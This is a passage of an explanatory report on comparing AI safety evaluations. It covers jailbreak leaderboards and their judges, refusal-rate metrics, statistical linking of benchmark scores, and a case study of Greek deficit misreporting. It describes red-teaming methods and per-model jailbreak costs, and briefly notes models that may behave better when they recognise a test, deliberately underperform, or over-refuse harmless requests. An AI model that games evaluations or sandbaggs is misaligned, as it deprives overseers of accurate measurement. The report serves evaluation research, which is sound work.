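|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Confident model | 0 | 50 | 50 |

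A student finishing a quiz might prefer the confident model, while a journalist might prefer the cautious one. Neither model's refusal rate shows whether it would help someone build a weapon.

The refusal rate also varied by subject. Both Claude models declined about a third of the history questions, while Opus 4 declined 62% of the music questions and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. Some refusals had other causes. Sonnet 4 declined to name the building where a well-known YouTuber got married because it considered the information private. OpenAI adds that models answer nearly all such questions correctly when they can browse, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about normal use.

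Anthropic made the opposite complaint after running its tests. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* reports that o3 was the hardest of OpenAI's models to misuse but refused too many questions. Each company could be right about the other's models, because the two companies asked different questions.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

An outside tester can avoid the conflict of interest that arises when one company grades another. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a leaderboard that compares how well different companies' safeguards resist jailbreaks. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), contrasts the leaderboard with developers' usual practice of comparing a new model with their own previous one.

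For the test in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber. Half of the goals are inherently dangerous technical requests, and in the other half the harmful purpose is explicit. The attacks combine publicly known techniques. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

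An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 54 of a domain's 72 goals (75%). To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight goals per domain and dropped it unless it succeeded on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new goals, again with a 50% threshold, and ran only those that passed on the full set. With a perfect judge, an attack that works on 75% of goals would fail the first round only about 3% of the time.

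| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are averages, equal to what Timm and colleagues spent testing each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found none in the other two models, so they used that result to estimate a lower bound on the cost instead. If 3 in every 1,000 possible attacks were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. Universal jailbreaks of this kind are therefore probably rarer than that, and finding one, if any exist, would probably cost at least $14,000.

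This bound doesn't cover attacks that adapt to a particular model. The researchers left those out because they take more resources to run, although they can work well against strong safeguards. Meeting FAR.AI's standard is therefore a minimum requirement and doesn't show that a model is safe.

The costs are less comparable than the jailbreak counts because they also depend on what each company charges for its model. If a developer doubled its prices, an attack would cost twice as much and the model would look twice as secure. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini, but Gemini's cost per jailbreak was 4.8 times as high. The published numbers imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Some of that difference may come from prices, and some from the number of attacks that reached the later rounds.

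Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost for two hypothetical attackers who stop as soon as they confirm one universal jailbreak. One tries each attack on a few goals before running a full test, and the other always runs the full test.

| Definition of cost | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending per jailbreak found, all domains | $58 | $278 | Above $14,000 |
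| Attacker who screens first, median domain | $164 | $393 | Above $14,000 |
| Attacker who always runs the full test, median domain | $925 | $3,300 | Above $14,000 |

The models stay in the same order, but Grok's cost varies by a factor of 16, and the order of the domains can change. In FAR.AI's announcement, cyber is Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. For the attacker who screens first, cyber costs $206, the most of any domain in which Grok had a universal jailbreak. This may be partly because the second calculation gives less weight to near-identical attacks.

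The announcement also overstates what the $58 buys by describing an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain. In the technical report, an attack counts if it is universal in just one domain, and no attack was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### What identical attacks measured

Before using any jailbreaks, the researchers sent each of the 360 goals to every model ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied at least once with one goal, Claude Fable 5 with none, and Grok 4.5 with 15. A simple refusal test would have ranked Sol and Gemini equally, although the researchers found no universal jailbreaks for one and many for the other.

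The models also classified the goals and labeled all of them harmful except a request about explosives, which Grok considered safe. The researchers counted a blocked request as a "harmful" label. So disagreement about what is harmful, which makes refusal rates hard to compare elsewhere, probably had little effect here.

The attacks didn't always reach the same layer of protection. In the test without jailbreaks, Claude Fable 5's service blocked every request before the model could generate a response. OpenAI's service blocked most biology and cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than 20% of those in each of the other three domains. Fable's result therefore mainly reflects the model and its filters together, rather than the model without safeguards.

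Reasoning settings also differed in the first round, when Fable and Sol used medium and Grok and Gemini used high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference can't explain why Fable and Sol did better. The limits on response length ranged from 8,192 tokens for Gemini to 128,000 for Fable and Sol, but the researchers found signs of truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the lower limit.

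### How often FAR.AI's judge was wrong

FAR.AI's judge was GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, which gave each response three scores. A response counted as a successful attack only if it complied with the request, addressed the attacker's goal, and contained enough items from a list of harmful details. This strict standard should produce few false positives but miss some successful attacks.

To check it, members of FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 responses by hand:

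| Model | Responses checked | Real successes | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 0 | 0% | Not measurable |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 0 | 2.0% | Not measurable |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 172 | 85 | 4.6% | 24.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 228 | 161 | 3.0% | 23.0% |
| All | 600 | 246 | 2.3% | 23.6% |

The judge's error rates were similar for Grok and Gemini, so they probably don't explain why Grok had more universal jailbreaks. But Gemini is the only one of the four models in the main ranking that appears in this check. The check contains no real successes against Claude or GPT, so the judge's miss rate on those models is unknown. People found no successes among 100 randomly chosen responses from each of the earlier Claude and GPT versions, so the true success rate for those versions was probably below about 3%.

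The overall false positive rate comes partly from these easy cases. Of the 354 responses that people labeled as failures, 200 came from Claude and GPT. The other 154 came from Grok and Gemini, and the judge wrongly flagged 6 of them, or 3.9%.

The false negative rate has a more serious problem. For Grok and Gemini, the researchers deliberately chose about equal numbers of responses that the judge had labeled successes and failures. This ensured that both verdicts received a thorough check, but the verdicts may not split equally among all attempts. The 400 responses break down like this:

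| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 188 | 6 | 194 |
| Judge: failure | 58 | 148 | 206 |

The judge was wrong in 6 of its 194 "success" verdicts (3%) and 58 of its 206 "failure" verdicts (28%). If it labeled most attempts as failures, it would miss many more successes for each one it caught, and its false negative rate over all attempts would be higher than 23.6%.

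Suppose, for example, that the judge labeled 30% of all attempts on these two models as successes. The standard correction for judge errors, with the published rates, gives a true attack success rate (ASR) of

(0.30 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) = 0.37.

We can also calculate the true rate directly from how often each verdict was right:

0.30 × 188/194 + 0.70 × 58/206 = 0.49.

The second result is more reliable because it accounts for the sampling, provided that the 400 responses are otherwise typical. The judge would then miss about 40% of real successes. If it had labeled more than half of all attempts as successes, the published false negative rate would be too high rather than too low. Testers who choose responses by verdict should also publish the share of all attempts that received each verdict, so readers can make this adjustment.

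Missed successes matter especially because of the 75% threshold. With the published error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of a domain's goals for its expected score to reach 75%:

(0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) = 0.98.

The judge may make fewer mistakes on the strongest attacks because their successes could be more obvious. Even so, the counts of 63 and 18 are probably too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.

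The human labels aren't perfect either. Two people independently labeled a fifth of the sample and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.80). The researchers gave the 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed to reviewers who saw neither verdict. The reviewers sided with the judge on 18, which cut the false negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6% and eliminated all five apparent successes against GPT-5.5. But nobody rechecked the responses on which the judge and the first label agreed, some of which both may have gotten wrong, so the review could raise the judge's measured accuracy but not lower it.

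### Grades and the resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium, offers a broader test called AILuminate. Version 1.0 covers hazards such as violent crimes, weapons of mass destruction, hate, privacy and sexual content. The prompts imitate two kinds of user, one naive and one with technical knowledge (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*). A panel of AI judges decides whether each response breaks the rules. The share of safe responses, compared with that of a set of reference systems, determines a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent.

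In October 2025, MLCommons added a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5. It gives each model the same questions with and without common jailbreaks and uses one judge for both. The result is the *resilience gap*:

resilience gap = share of safe responses without attacks − share of safe responses under attack.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that attacks lowered the grades of 35 of the 39 text models and reduced the average share of safe responses by 19.81 percentage points. For five models that also accept images, the average fell by 25.27 points. Each type of attack worked much better on some models than on others, so a different mix of attacks might have produced a different ranking.

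The gap measures how much attacks weaken a model, which isn't the same as how safe the model is. In this invented example, model A is safer than model B under both conditions but has the larger gap:

| Model | Safe responses without attacks | Safe responses under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 85% | 14 points |
| B | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

A buyer would need both percentages. Part of a gap could also come from the judge's mistakes. Goel and colleagues kept the judge constant, but attacks can change how often a judge makes mistakes.

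The results can't help anyone choose between companies yet. Under MLCommons' policy for tests in development, version 0.5 covers only models that anyone can download and does not name them in the results. MLCommons planned public leaderboards for version 1.0.

MLCommons and FAR.AI also chose to tolerate opposite kinds of error. AILuminate's designers set its thresholds to minimize the number of unsafe responses that pass as safe, which makes false alarms more likely. FAR.AI's judge rarely raises false alarms but misses many successful attacks. If both tested the same model with the same attacks, AILuminate's judge would probably report a higher success rate. Each test may rank models well, but scores from the two tests aren't comparable.

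### Tests that cover dozens of models

A model can get a perfect score on a jailbreak test by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a safety index, published on December 1, that penalizes this. The index tests 56 models on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same subjects. It then combines the share of harmful requests each model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

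When a combined score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, the ranking of models can depend on how much more. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If the refusal rate gets two thirds of the weight, A scores 89 and B scores 92. If it gets four fifths, A scores 93 and B scores 91. Someone who runs a chatbot for teenagers and someone who runs a medical search service should probably each look at the two rates separately.

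The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as chemical weapons and child abuse. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgment. This makes the scores easier to compare, because developers have little reason to disagree about which requests are harmful. However, a model's rank doesn't reflect how it handles the subjects on which companies' policies differ most.

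Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters. It runs open models on its own computers without safety classifiers. The procedures differ because its index is meant to measure what a determined user could get from each model, and someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. Adding classifiers to the open models would make the comparison worse for that purpose. For a bank that plans to run an open model behind its own filters, the index would probably underestimate how safe the system will be.

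The security company Gray Swan tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on 54 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks through:

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Because the label gives the number of attempts, readers won't mistake these figures for the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. Readers also can't compare the figures with FAR.AI's costs, because a model could resist 97% of single attempts and still be vulnerable to one attack that works nearly every time, or fail on 6% of attempts without being vulnerable to any reliable attack.

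Gray Swan also holds competitions in which people try to get past the safeguards of anonymous models for prizes. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times. The success rate was 2.8% per message, but 1,179 participants (26%) got past at least one model. Both figures are accurate, but a company that published only the per-message rate would leave a more favorable impression.

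Participants in such a competition can invent attacks that a fixed list would miss, but the tester has less control, since participants learn as they go and may try harder on one model than on another. The per-message rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Differences in effort seem unlikely to explain a gap that large, but they could easily reverse the order of two models with similar rates.

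### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes don't sell models, and developers sometimes give them access to models before release. According to NIST, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. During a limited period of access, they ran "separate but complementary tests" and shared their findings with OpenAI.

Dividing the work lets two institutes cover more risks in the time available, but it can't show whether they would get the same result on the same test. Suppose the American team measures hacking and finds little danger, while the British team measures biology and finds a lot. The model may be better at biology than at hacking, or the British team may be better at drawing out a model's abilities. Statisticians had a similar problem when they redesigned the US unemployment survey, and at first mistook an effect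 of the parallel survey for an effect of the new questionnaire.

If both institutes also ran one small test on the same model, they could measure how much the scores depend on the team doing the testing. They would need to agree on the questions but could each use their own tools and prompts. If one team got 40% and the other 60%, readers would know that a 20-point gap between the institutes' other results could come from the testers. Once the teams knew the cause, they could adopt the better method or report results from both.

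Companies would benefit from such work too. After its exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI concluded that more standardized testing tools would make future exchanges easier. It named the American and British institutes among the organizations that could help.

### How long a common test lasts

Even a fair test can quickly become too easy. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for models to attack. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range the institute had built. A saturated test can no longer rank models, but it can still show that they have passed a certain level of danger, which may be all a regulator needs.

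Jailbreak tests can also lose their value if developers train their models to resist the particular attacks on the list. FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted report before publication so they could improve their safeguards. This was the responsible choice, since the attacks could help someone build a weapon. But if Grok's developer blocks only those attacks, Grok's next score may improve much more than its resistance to new ones. Models may also recognize a familiar test and behave better than they otherwise would.

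Keeping test items secret slows this down. Gray Swan keeps its items private so that they stay out of training data, and AILuminate uses hidden prompts for official results and public ones for practice. However, MLCommons took the prompts for its draft jailbreak benchmark from the practice set, so developers could have trained on them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts are really harmful, which is a serious limitation because many prompts in one public jailbreak test turned out to be innocuous.

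Testers can instead replace the test regularly, but every replacement causes a break in series. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks improve and may add the adaptive attacks it left out of the first version. The cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 could then fall from above $14,000 to a few hundred dollars without any change in the model. Running both versions on some of the same models, as in double-coding, would show how much of the fall came from the new test.

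## Statistical linking of scores from different tests

When testers run two different tests on some of the same models, they learn how the tests relate and can then compare models that took only one of them. Statisticians call this linking, and a major use of it in official statistics is for prices.

### Linking prices across regions

The International Comparison Program, which the World Bank coordinates, estimates how much money people in each country need to buy the same goods and services. Economists use the results to compare living standards, because market exchange rates don't reflect local prices for things like rent and haircuts. Shoppers in Senegal and Thailand buy different things, so each region has its own list of products to price. To make the results comparable across regions, countries in every region also price a shared list of products.

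Suppose a set of these shared products costs 100 crowns in country A and 400 pesos in country B, which is in another region. One crown is worth 4 pesos. Country C is in B's region and hasn't priced the shared products, but on the regional list, whatever costs 1 peso in B costs 3 dinars in C. One crown is therefore worth 4 × 3 = 12 dinars, and a salary of 24,000 dinars in C buys about as much as 2,000 crowns in A.

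The program used a link of this kind in 2005, when 18 countries priced the shared list. The economists Angus Deaton and Bettina Aten later argued that the link had made prices in much of Asia and Africa look too high. One suspected reason was that some of the shared products were rare and expensive in poorer countries. Such an error is hard to notice because it shifts a whole region's prices together without affecting comparisons within the region. For the 2011 round, the program extended the shared list to all participating countries.

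### The Rosetta Stone model

Scores on different AI tests are like prices in different currencies. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78% on one set of math problems and 19% on a harder one, according to the research organization Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, use overlapping results to put models and tests on one scale. Their formula for the score of model m on test b is

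score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

- **C_m** is the model's capability.
- **D_b** is the test's difficulty.
- **α_b** is the test's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A test whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope.
- **σ** is the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%.

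The scale has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would not change any predictions. It has no natural unit either. Ho and colleagues therefore use WinoGrande, a test of common sense, as an anchor, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

In this invented example, test X is the anchor, test Y also has a slope of 1, and only model P has taken both:

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y |
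|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 50% |
| Q | Not tested | 73% |

P's score on X gives it a capability of 1. It scored 50% on Y, so Y's difficulty must also be 1. Q's capability is one unit higher, at 2, so its predicted score on X is 88%.

The prediction depends on P being a typical model. If P's developer had trained it heavily on Y's subject, P might have scored 62% on Y. Y's estimated difficulty would then be about 0.5, and Q's predicted score on X would fall to 82%, even though Q had not changed. A good link therefore requires many shared models with different strengths.

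Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. They left out models with three or fewer scores, then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduced the remaining scores.

The formula resembles one from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. That theory normally uses the answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues use each model's overall percentage because many tests have no public record of individual answers.

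### Predicting a score on a test the model never took

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch's current scale for both WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

Suppose a model scores 59% on WeirdML and has never taken ARC-AGI. Solving the formula for capability gives

C = 145.4 + ln(0.59/0.41)/0.08 = 150.

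Its predicted score on ARC-AGI is then

σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = 72%.

A single score is a weak basis for such a prediction. The table shows what happens if the WeirdML score is 5 points higher or lower:

| WeirdML score | Implied capability | Predicted ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 147.4 | 60% |
| 59% | 150.0 | 72% |
| 64% | 152.6 | 82% |

A 5-point error on the first test becomes an error of at least 10 points on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. In practice, the fit uses all of a model's scores, so errors on different tests partly cancel out.

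Unlike a comparability ratio, this kind of conversion never predicts a score above 100%. But it can't distinguish between two models that have the same score on their only test, as o3 and o1 did on the easier version of the virology test.

### How well the formula fits

Ho and colleagues measured the fit with R², which is 1 when the predictions are perfect. It averaged 0.71 for tests with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for tests with more than 40. These figures describe scores used in the fit, so predictions for a test that a model never took will probably be less accurate.

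The errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for image tasks. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham, who found that most of the variation in scores came from two factors, general capability and "Claudiness", his name for being good at code but poor at vision and math.

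More recent models still differ in this way. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general scale but 3 points lower on software engineering. A single number is therefore a reasonable summary of general ability, but it can rank two closely matched models in the wrong order for a particular skill.

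The formula is least reliable for tests that nearly all models fail. Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest and hardest tests, because few models have done well on them. Near 0% or 100%, a large change in capability hardly affects the score. On ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 52% corresponds to a gain of 0.4 points of capability, while going from 97% to 99% corresponds to more than 5. A regulator may care most about the hardest tests of dangerous skills, where low scores give little indication of how much more capable a model would have to become to be dangerous.

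### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It now anchors the scale to two models instead of a test, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

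Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests and 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the tests itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14, most of them older. Epoch acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering results, and uses its own runs and the leaderboards to limit the effect.

Epoch also adjusts some scores before fitting. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options would earn about 25%, so Epoch resets that level to zero. An early version of the math test FrontierMath had errors in about 40% of its questions, and Epoch raised the scores to allow for them. If a model has several scores on one test, Epoch keeps the highest. Using the highest score suits an estimate of what a model can do, but would be the wrong choice for estimating how it usually behaves.

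The index recently switched to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The ranges can be wide enough that two models with different estimates overlap. OpenAI's o1 has an estimate of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has an estimate of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3.

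Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Readers comparing scores should therefore take them from the same version of the index.

Scores from different indexes shouldn't be mixed. Anthropic publishes its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the same method but adds internal tests. According to *Epoch AI*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the internal tests to the public data. Anthropic also released its scores only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off that chart.

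### Linking scores for dangerous capabilities

Of the three safety metrics, dangerous-capability scores are the best candidates for linking because they measure skill, as ordinary AI tests do. Epoch AI has already linked scores from hacking tests in its Cyber ECI. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this index adds 34 cybersecurity tests because Epoch's general index includes almost none.

The first results appeared in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which covered about fifteen tests. Many of the scores came from developers' own reports, and the tests allowed different numbers of attempts:

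| Test | Attempts behind each score |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges | 1 |
| Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, on smart contracts | 8 |
| OpenAI's hacking challenges | 12 |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | 16 |

Linking can account for different tests allowing different numbers of attempts, because extra attempts make a test easier and an easier test gets a lower fitted difficulty. This requires every model that takes a given test to have the same number of attempts. The formula also assumes that extra attempts help equally capable models by the same amount, which may be untrue.

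OpenAI changed the setup of its hacking challenges between o3 and GPT-5. Epoch treated the old and new versions as separate tests and linked them through the models' results on other tests, so it needed no conversion factor between them. Statistical fitting alone could not have established whether several developers' results on another test, CyScenarioBench, were comparable. Epoch asked the company that created the test, which confirmed that they were.

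Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch found that people who had thought the two models were about equal had either relied on tests that both models nearly aced or used results from an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Linking solved the problem of the easy tests, but telling the two versions apart required careful records of which one produced each result.

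Developers that let anyone download their models can be compared on the same scale. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best downloadable model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores the leading closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

These estimates are useful for detecting large gaps between models, but the intervals for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 overlap even though Epoch considers one of them much better at developing attacks. A developer seeking the EU code's exemption from outside testing would need more precise evidence.

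The choice of tests can also affect the result. Ho and colleagues warn that splitting one test into two similar halves gives it double weight. The Cyber ECI counts the UK institute's challenges as four tests, one per difficulty level. This lets the fit use more of the information in the challenges, but any peculiarity of the institute's methods could also count up to four times.

The Cyber ECI can't show whether hacking ability is growing faster than general ability, because Epoch AI scales each domain's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Only sudden jumps or differences between models are meaningful. Refusals and deliberate underperformance also count as lack of skill unless testers find and remove them first.

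### Why refusal rates need two dimensions

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it recognizes them better or because it refuses more of everything, and one number can't represent both. The two invented models whose ranking reversed when the weights of a safety index changed are an example. Model A refused 99% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, while model B refused 90% and 5%. A single safety scale would have to put A above B to predict the results on harmful requests, and B above A to predict the results on harmless ones.

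Two numbers based on a model's refusal rates can describe the difference. Both use log-odds, which for a refusal rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the same transformation used above to turn test scores into capabilities. The gap between the model's log-odds of refusing harmful requests and its log-odds of refusing harmless ones measures how well it tells them apart. Their average measures how cautious the model is.

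| Model | Log-odds, harmful | Log-odds, harmless | Gap: telling them apart | Average: caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | −0.8 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| B | 2.2 | −2.9 | 5.1 | −0.4 |

The models are almost equally good at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and differ mainly in caution. A developer could move A closer to B by making it less cautious, without making it any better at telling the two kinds of request apart. To link refusal tests in this way, testers would need to run some of the same models on both harmful and harmless requests in each test.

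The shared requests would also have to mean the same thing to every developer. Educational testers check for questions that are harder for one group of students than for another of equal ability, which they call differential item functioning. A request for dark comedy about suicide could cause the same problem, because one company may train its models to decline it while another may allow it. Like the products that were ordinary in one region and luxuries in another, such requests would distort the link for all of a company's models at once. Requests that every developer forbids would be more reliable links.

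Testers can detect these requests only if they have results for each one. Batzner and colleagues show that their public database can support item response theory analysis of individual items, but their small example covers science questions, judging tasks and word puzzles rather than safety. The word puzzles were generally harder and varied more in difficulty, so they would probably remain useful for longer than the science questions. The same analysis of a refusal test could show which requests still distinguish between models.

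### Why attack success rates are the hardest to link

The formula can be rewritten for jailbreaks by replacing capability with the model's resistance and difficulty with the strength of the attacks:

ASR = σ(α × (strength − resistance)).

As with hacking tests, testers could handle different numbers of attempts by treating the attack success rate after one attempt and the rate after 20 as separate tests. The larger problem is that resistance to one attack may be a poor predictor of resistance to another. MLCommons found that each type of attack worked much better on some models than on others, so a single resistance score would leave large errors.

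Developers can also improve a model's result on one test without improving its results on others. Suppose two lists of attacks succeeded equally often against earlier models, and each succeeds 30% of the time against a new one. The developer then trains the new model to block the attacks on the first list, and their success rate falls to 2%. A link based on the earlier models would predict 2% on the second list too, but the true rate might still be 30%. Studying for a specific test can cause the same error in educational testing, but a developer can patch a known jailbreak within days and leave similar ones open.

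The strongest safeguards are a further difficulty because their ASR is often zero. A zero sets no upper limit on resistance, just as a perfect exam score sets no upper limit on ability. Epoch replaces perfect scores with 99.9% before fitting, and Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index is sensitive to this choice. In a jailbreak test with a slope of 1, replacing a zero with 0.1% rather than 0.01% would change the resistance implied by that test by 2.3 units, more than the difference between an ASR of 50% and one of 10%. The ranking of the safest models could therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of replacement value.

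Linking might still work for a set of secret attacks over a short period, if testers recorded each model's safeguards and repeated the tests after every update. For most purposes, giving all the models the same new attacks would be simpler and more reliable.

### How much data a link needs

The fit must estimate one number for each model and two for each test, except for the two numbers that the anchor fixes. Ho and colleagues therefore had 179 + 2 × 38 − 2 = 253 unknowns and about five scores for each. Safety testers usually have far less. Suppose five developers each have two models and a private test of their own, and an outside institute offers one common test:

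| Tests taken | Scores | Unknowns | What readers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own test only | 10 | 18 | Nothing about how the developers compare |
| Own test and the common test | 20 | 20 | The comparison on the common test, and no more |
| All six tests on every model | 60 | 20 | A linked scale, and where it fails |

With 20 scores and 20 unknowns, the formula could typically fit the results perfectly even if its assumptions were wrong. The developers' own tests would not help compare companies, because no rival had taken them. Errors like those that exposed the specialization of Claude and Gemini would show up only with the extra scores in the last row.

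Not every model has to take every test. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model in its general index, which seems a sensible minimum for dangerous capabilities too. Each test also needs several models in common with other tests, from more than one developer, so that one company's specialty doesn't determine the test's estimated difficulty. For every score, testers should record the model version, active safeguards, elicitation method, number of attempts and judge. Public databases could supply some of these scores, but most of their records lack these details.

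Developers could create many of the missing links by exchanging tests, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. If two developers each ran two private hacking tests on four of their own models and four of the other's, all eight models would have scores on the same four tests. The developers would then have 32 scores from which to estimate 14 unknowns, and neither would have to publish its questions.

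## Case histories: incentives, verification and confidentiality

Metadata, conversion ratios and linked scales depend on producers honestly reporting what they found. A linked scale converts a false score as accurately as a true one. AI developers have a commercial interest in good safety scores, and governments sometimes have a similar interest in good economic figures. A few governments have published wrong numbers despite international rules against it.

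### Greek deficits under European rules

EU countries report their government deficits and debts to Eurostat twice a year, using the same accounting rules. A government whose deficit exceeds the EU's limit of 3% of GDP faces EU supervision and possibly sanctions, so governments have an incentive to report low deficits.

In March 2004, Greece reported deficits below the limit for each of the previous four years. By September, after questions from Eurostat and an audit by the Greek government, all four were above it. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) gives both sets of figures:

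| Year | Deficit reported in March 2004 | Deficit reported in September 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.0% of GDP | 4.1% |
| 2001 | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 2002 | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 2003 | 1.7% | 4.6% |

Military equipment was the largest item in the first three years. Greek officials had told Eurostat they had full information on deliveries, but this information was confidential, and the accounts recorded only a small part of the equipment. The missing spending came to 1.9% of GDP in 2000 alone.

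Eurostat then watched Greece more closely than any other member state. It agreed on an action plan with the Greek authorities, visited repeatedly, and attached warnings to the Greek figures five times between 2005 and 2009. In April 2009, Greece reported a deficit of 4.8% for 2008. After Eurostat questioned the social security accounts, Greece raised the figure to 5.0%, which Eurostat accepted. Greece raised the figure again, to 5.6% on October 2 and, after a change of government, to 7.7% on October 21.

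The European Commission went through the revision item by item and found a mixture of falsification, error and guesswork:

| Item | Added to the 2008 deficit since April | The Commission's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital debts | €2,600 million | Deliberate omissions before; an unjustified addition afterwards |
| Tax revenue | €650 million | Probably an optimistic estimate |
| Interest | €450 million | Deliberate misreporting |
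| Closed government accounts | €300 million | Deliberate misreporting |
| Canceled swap contracts | €210 million | Deliberate misreporting |
| Everything else | €2,102 million | Mostly errors and open questions |

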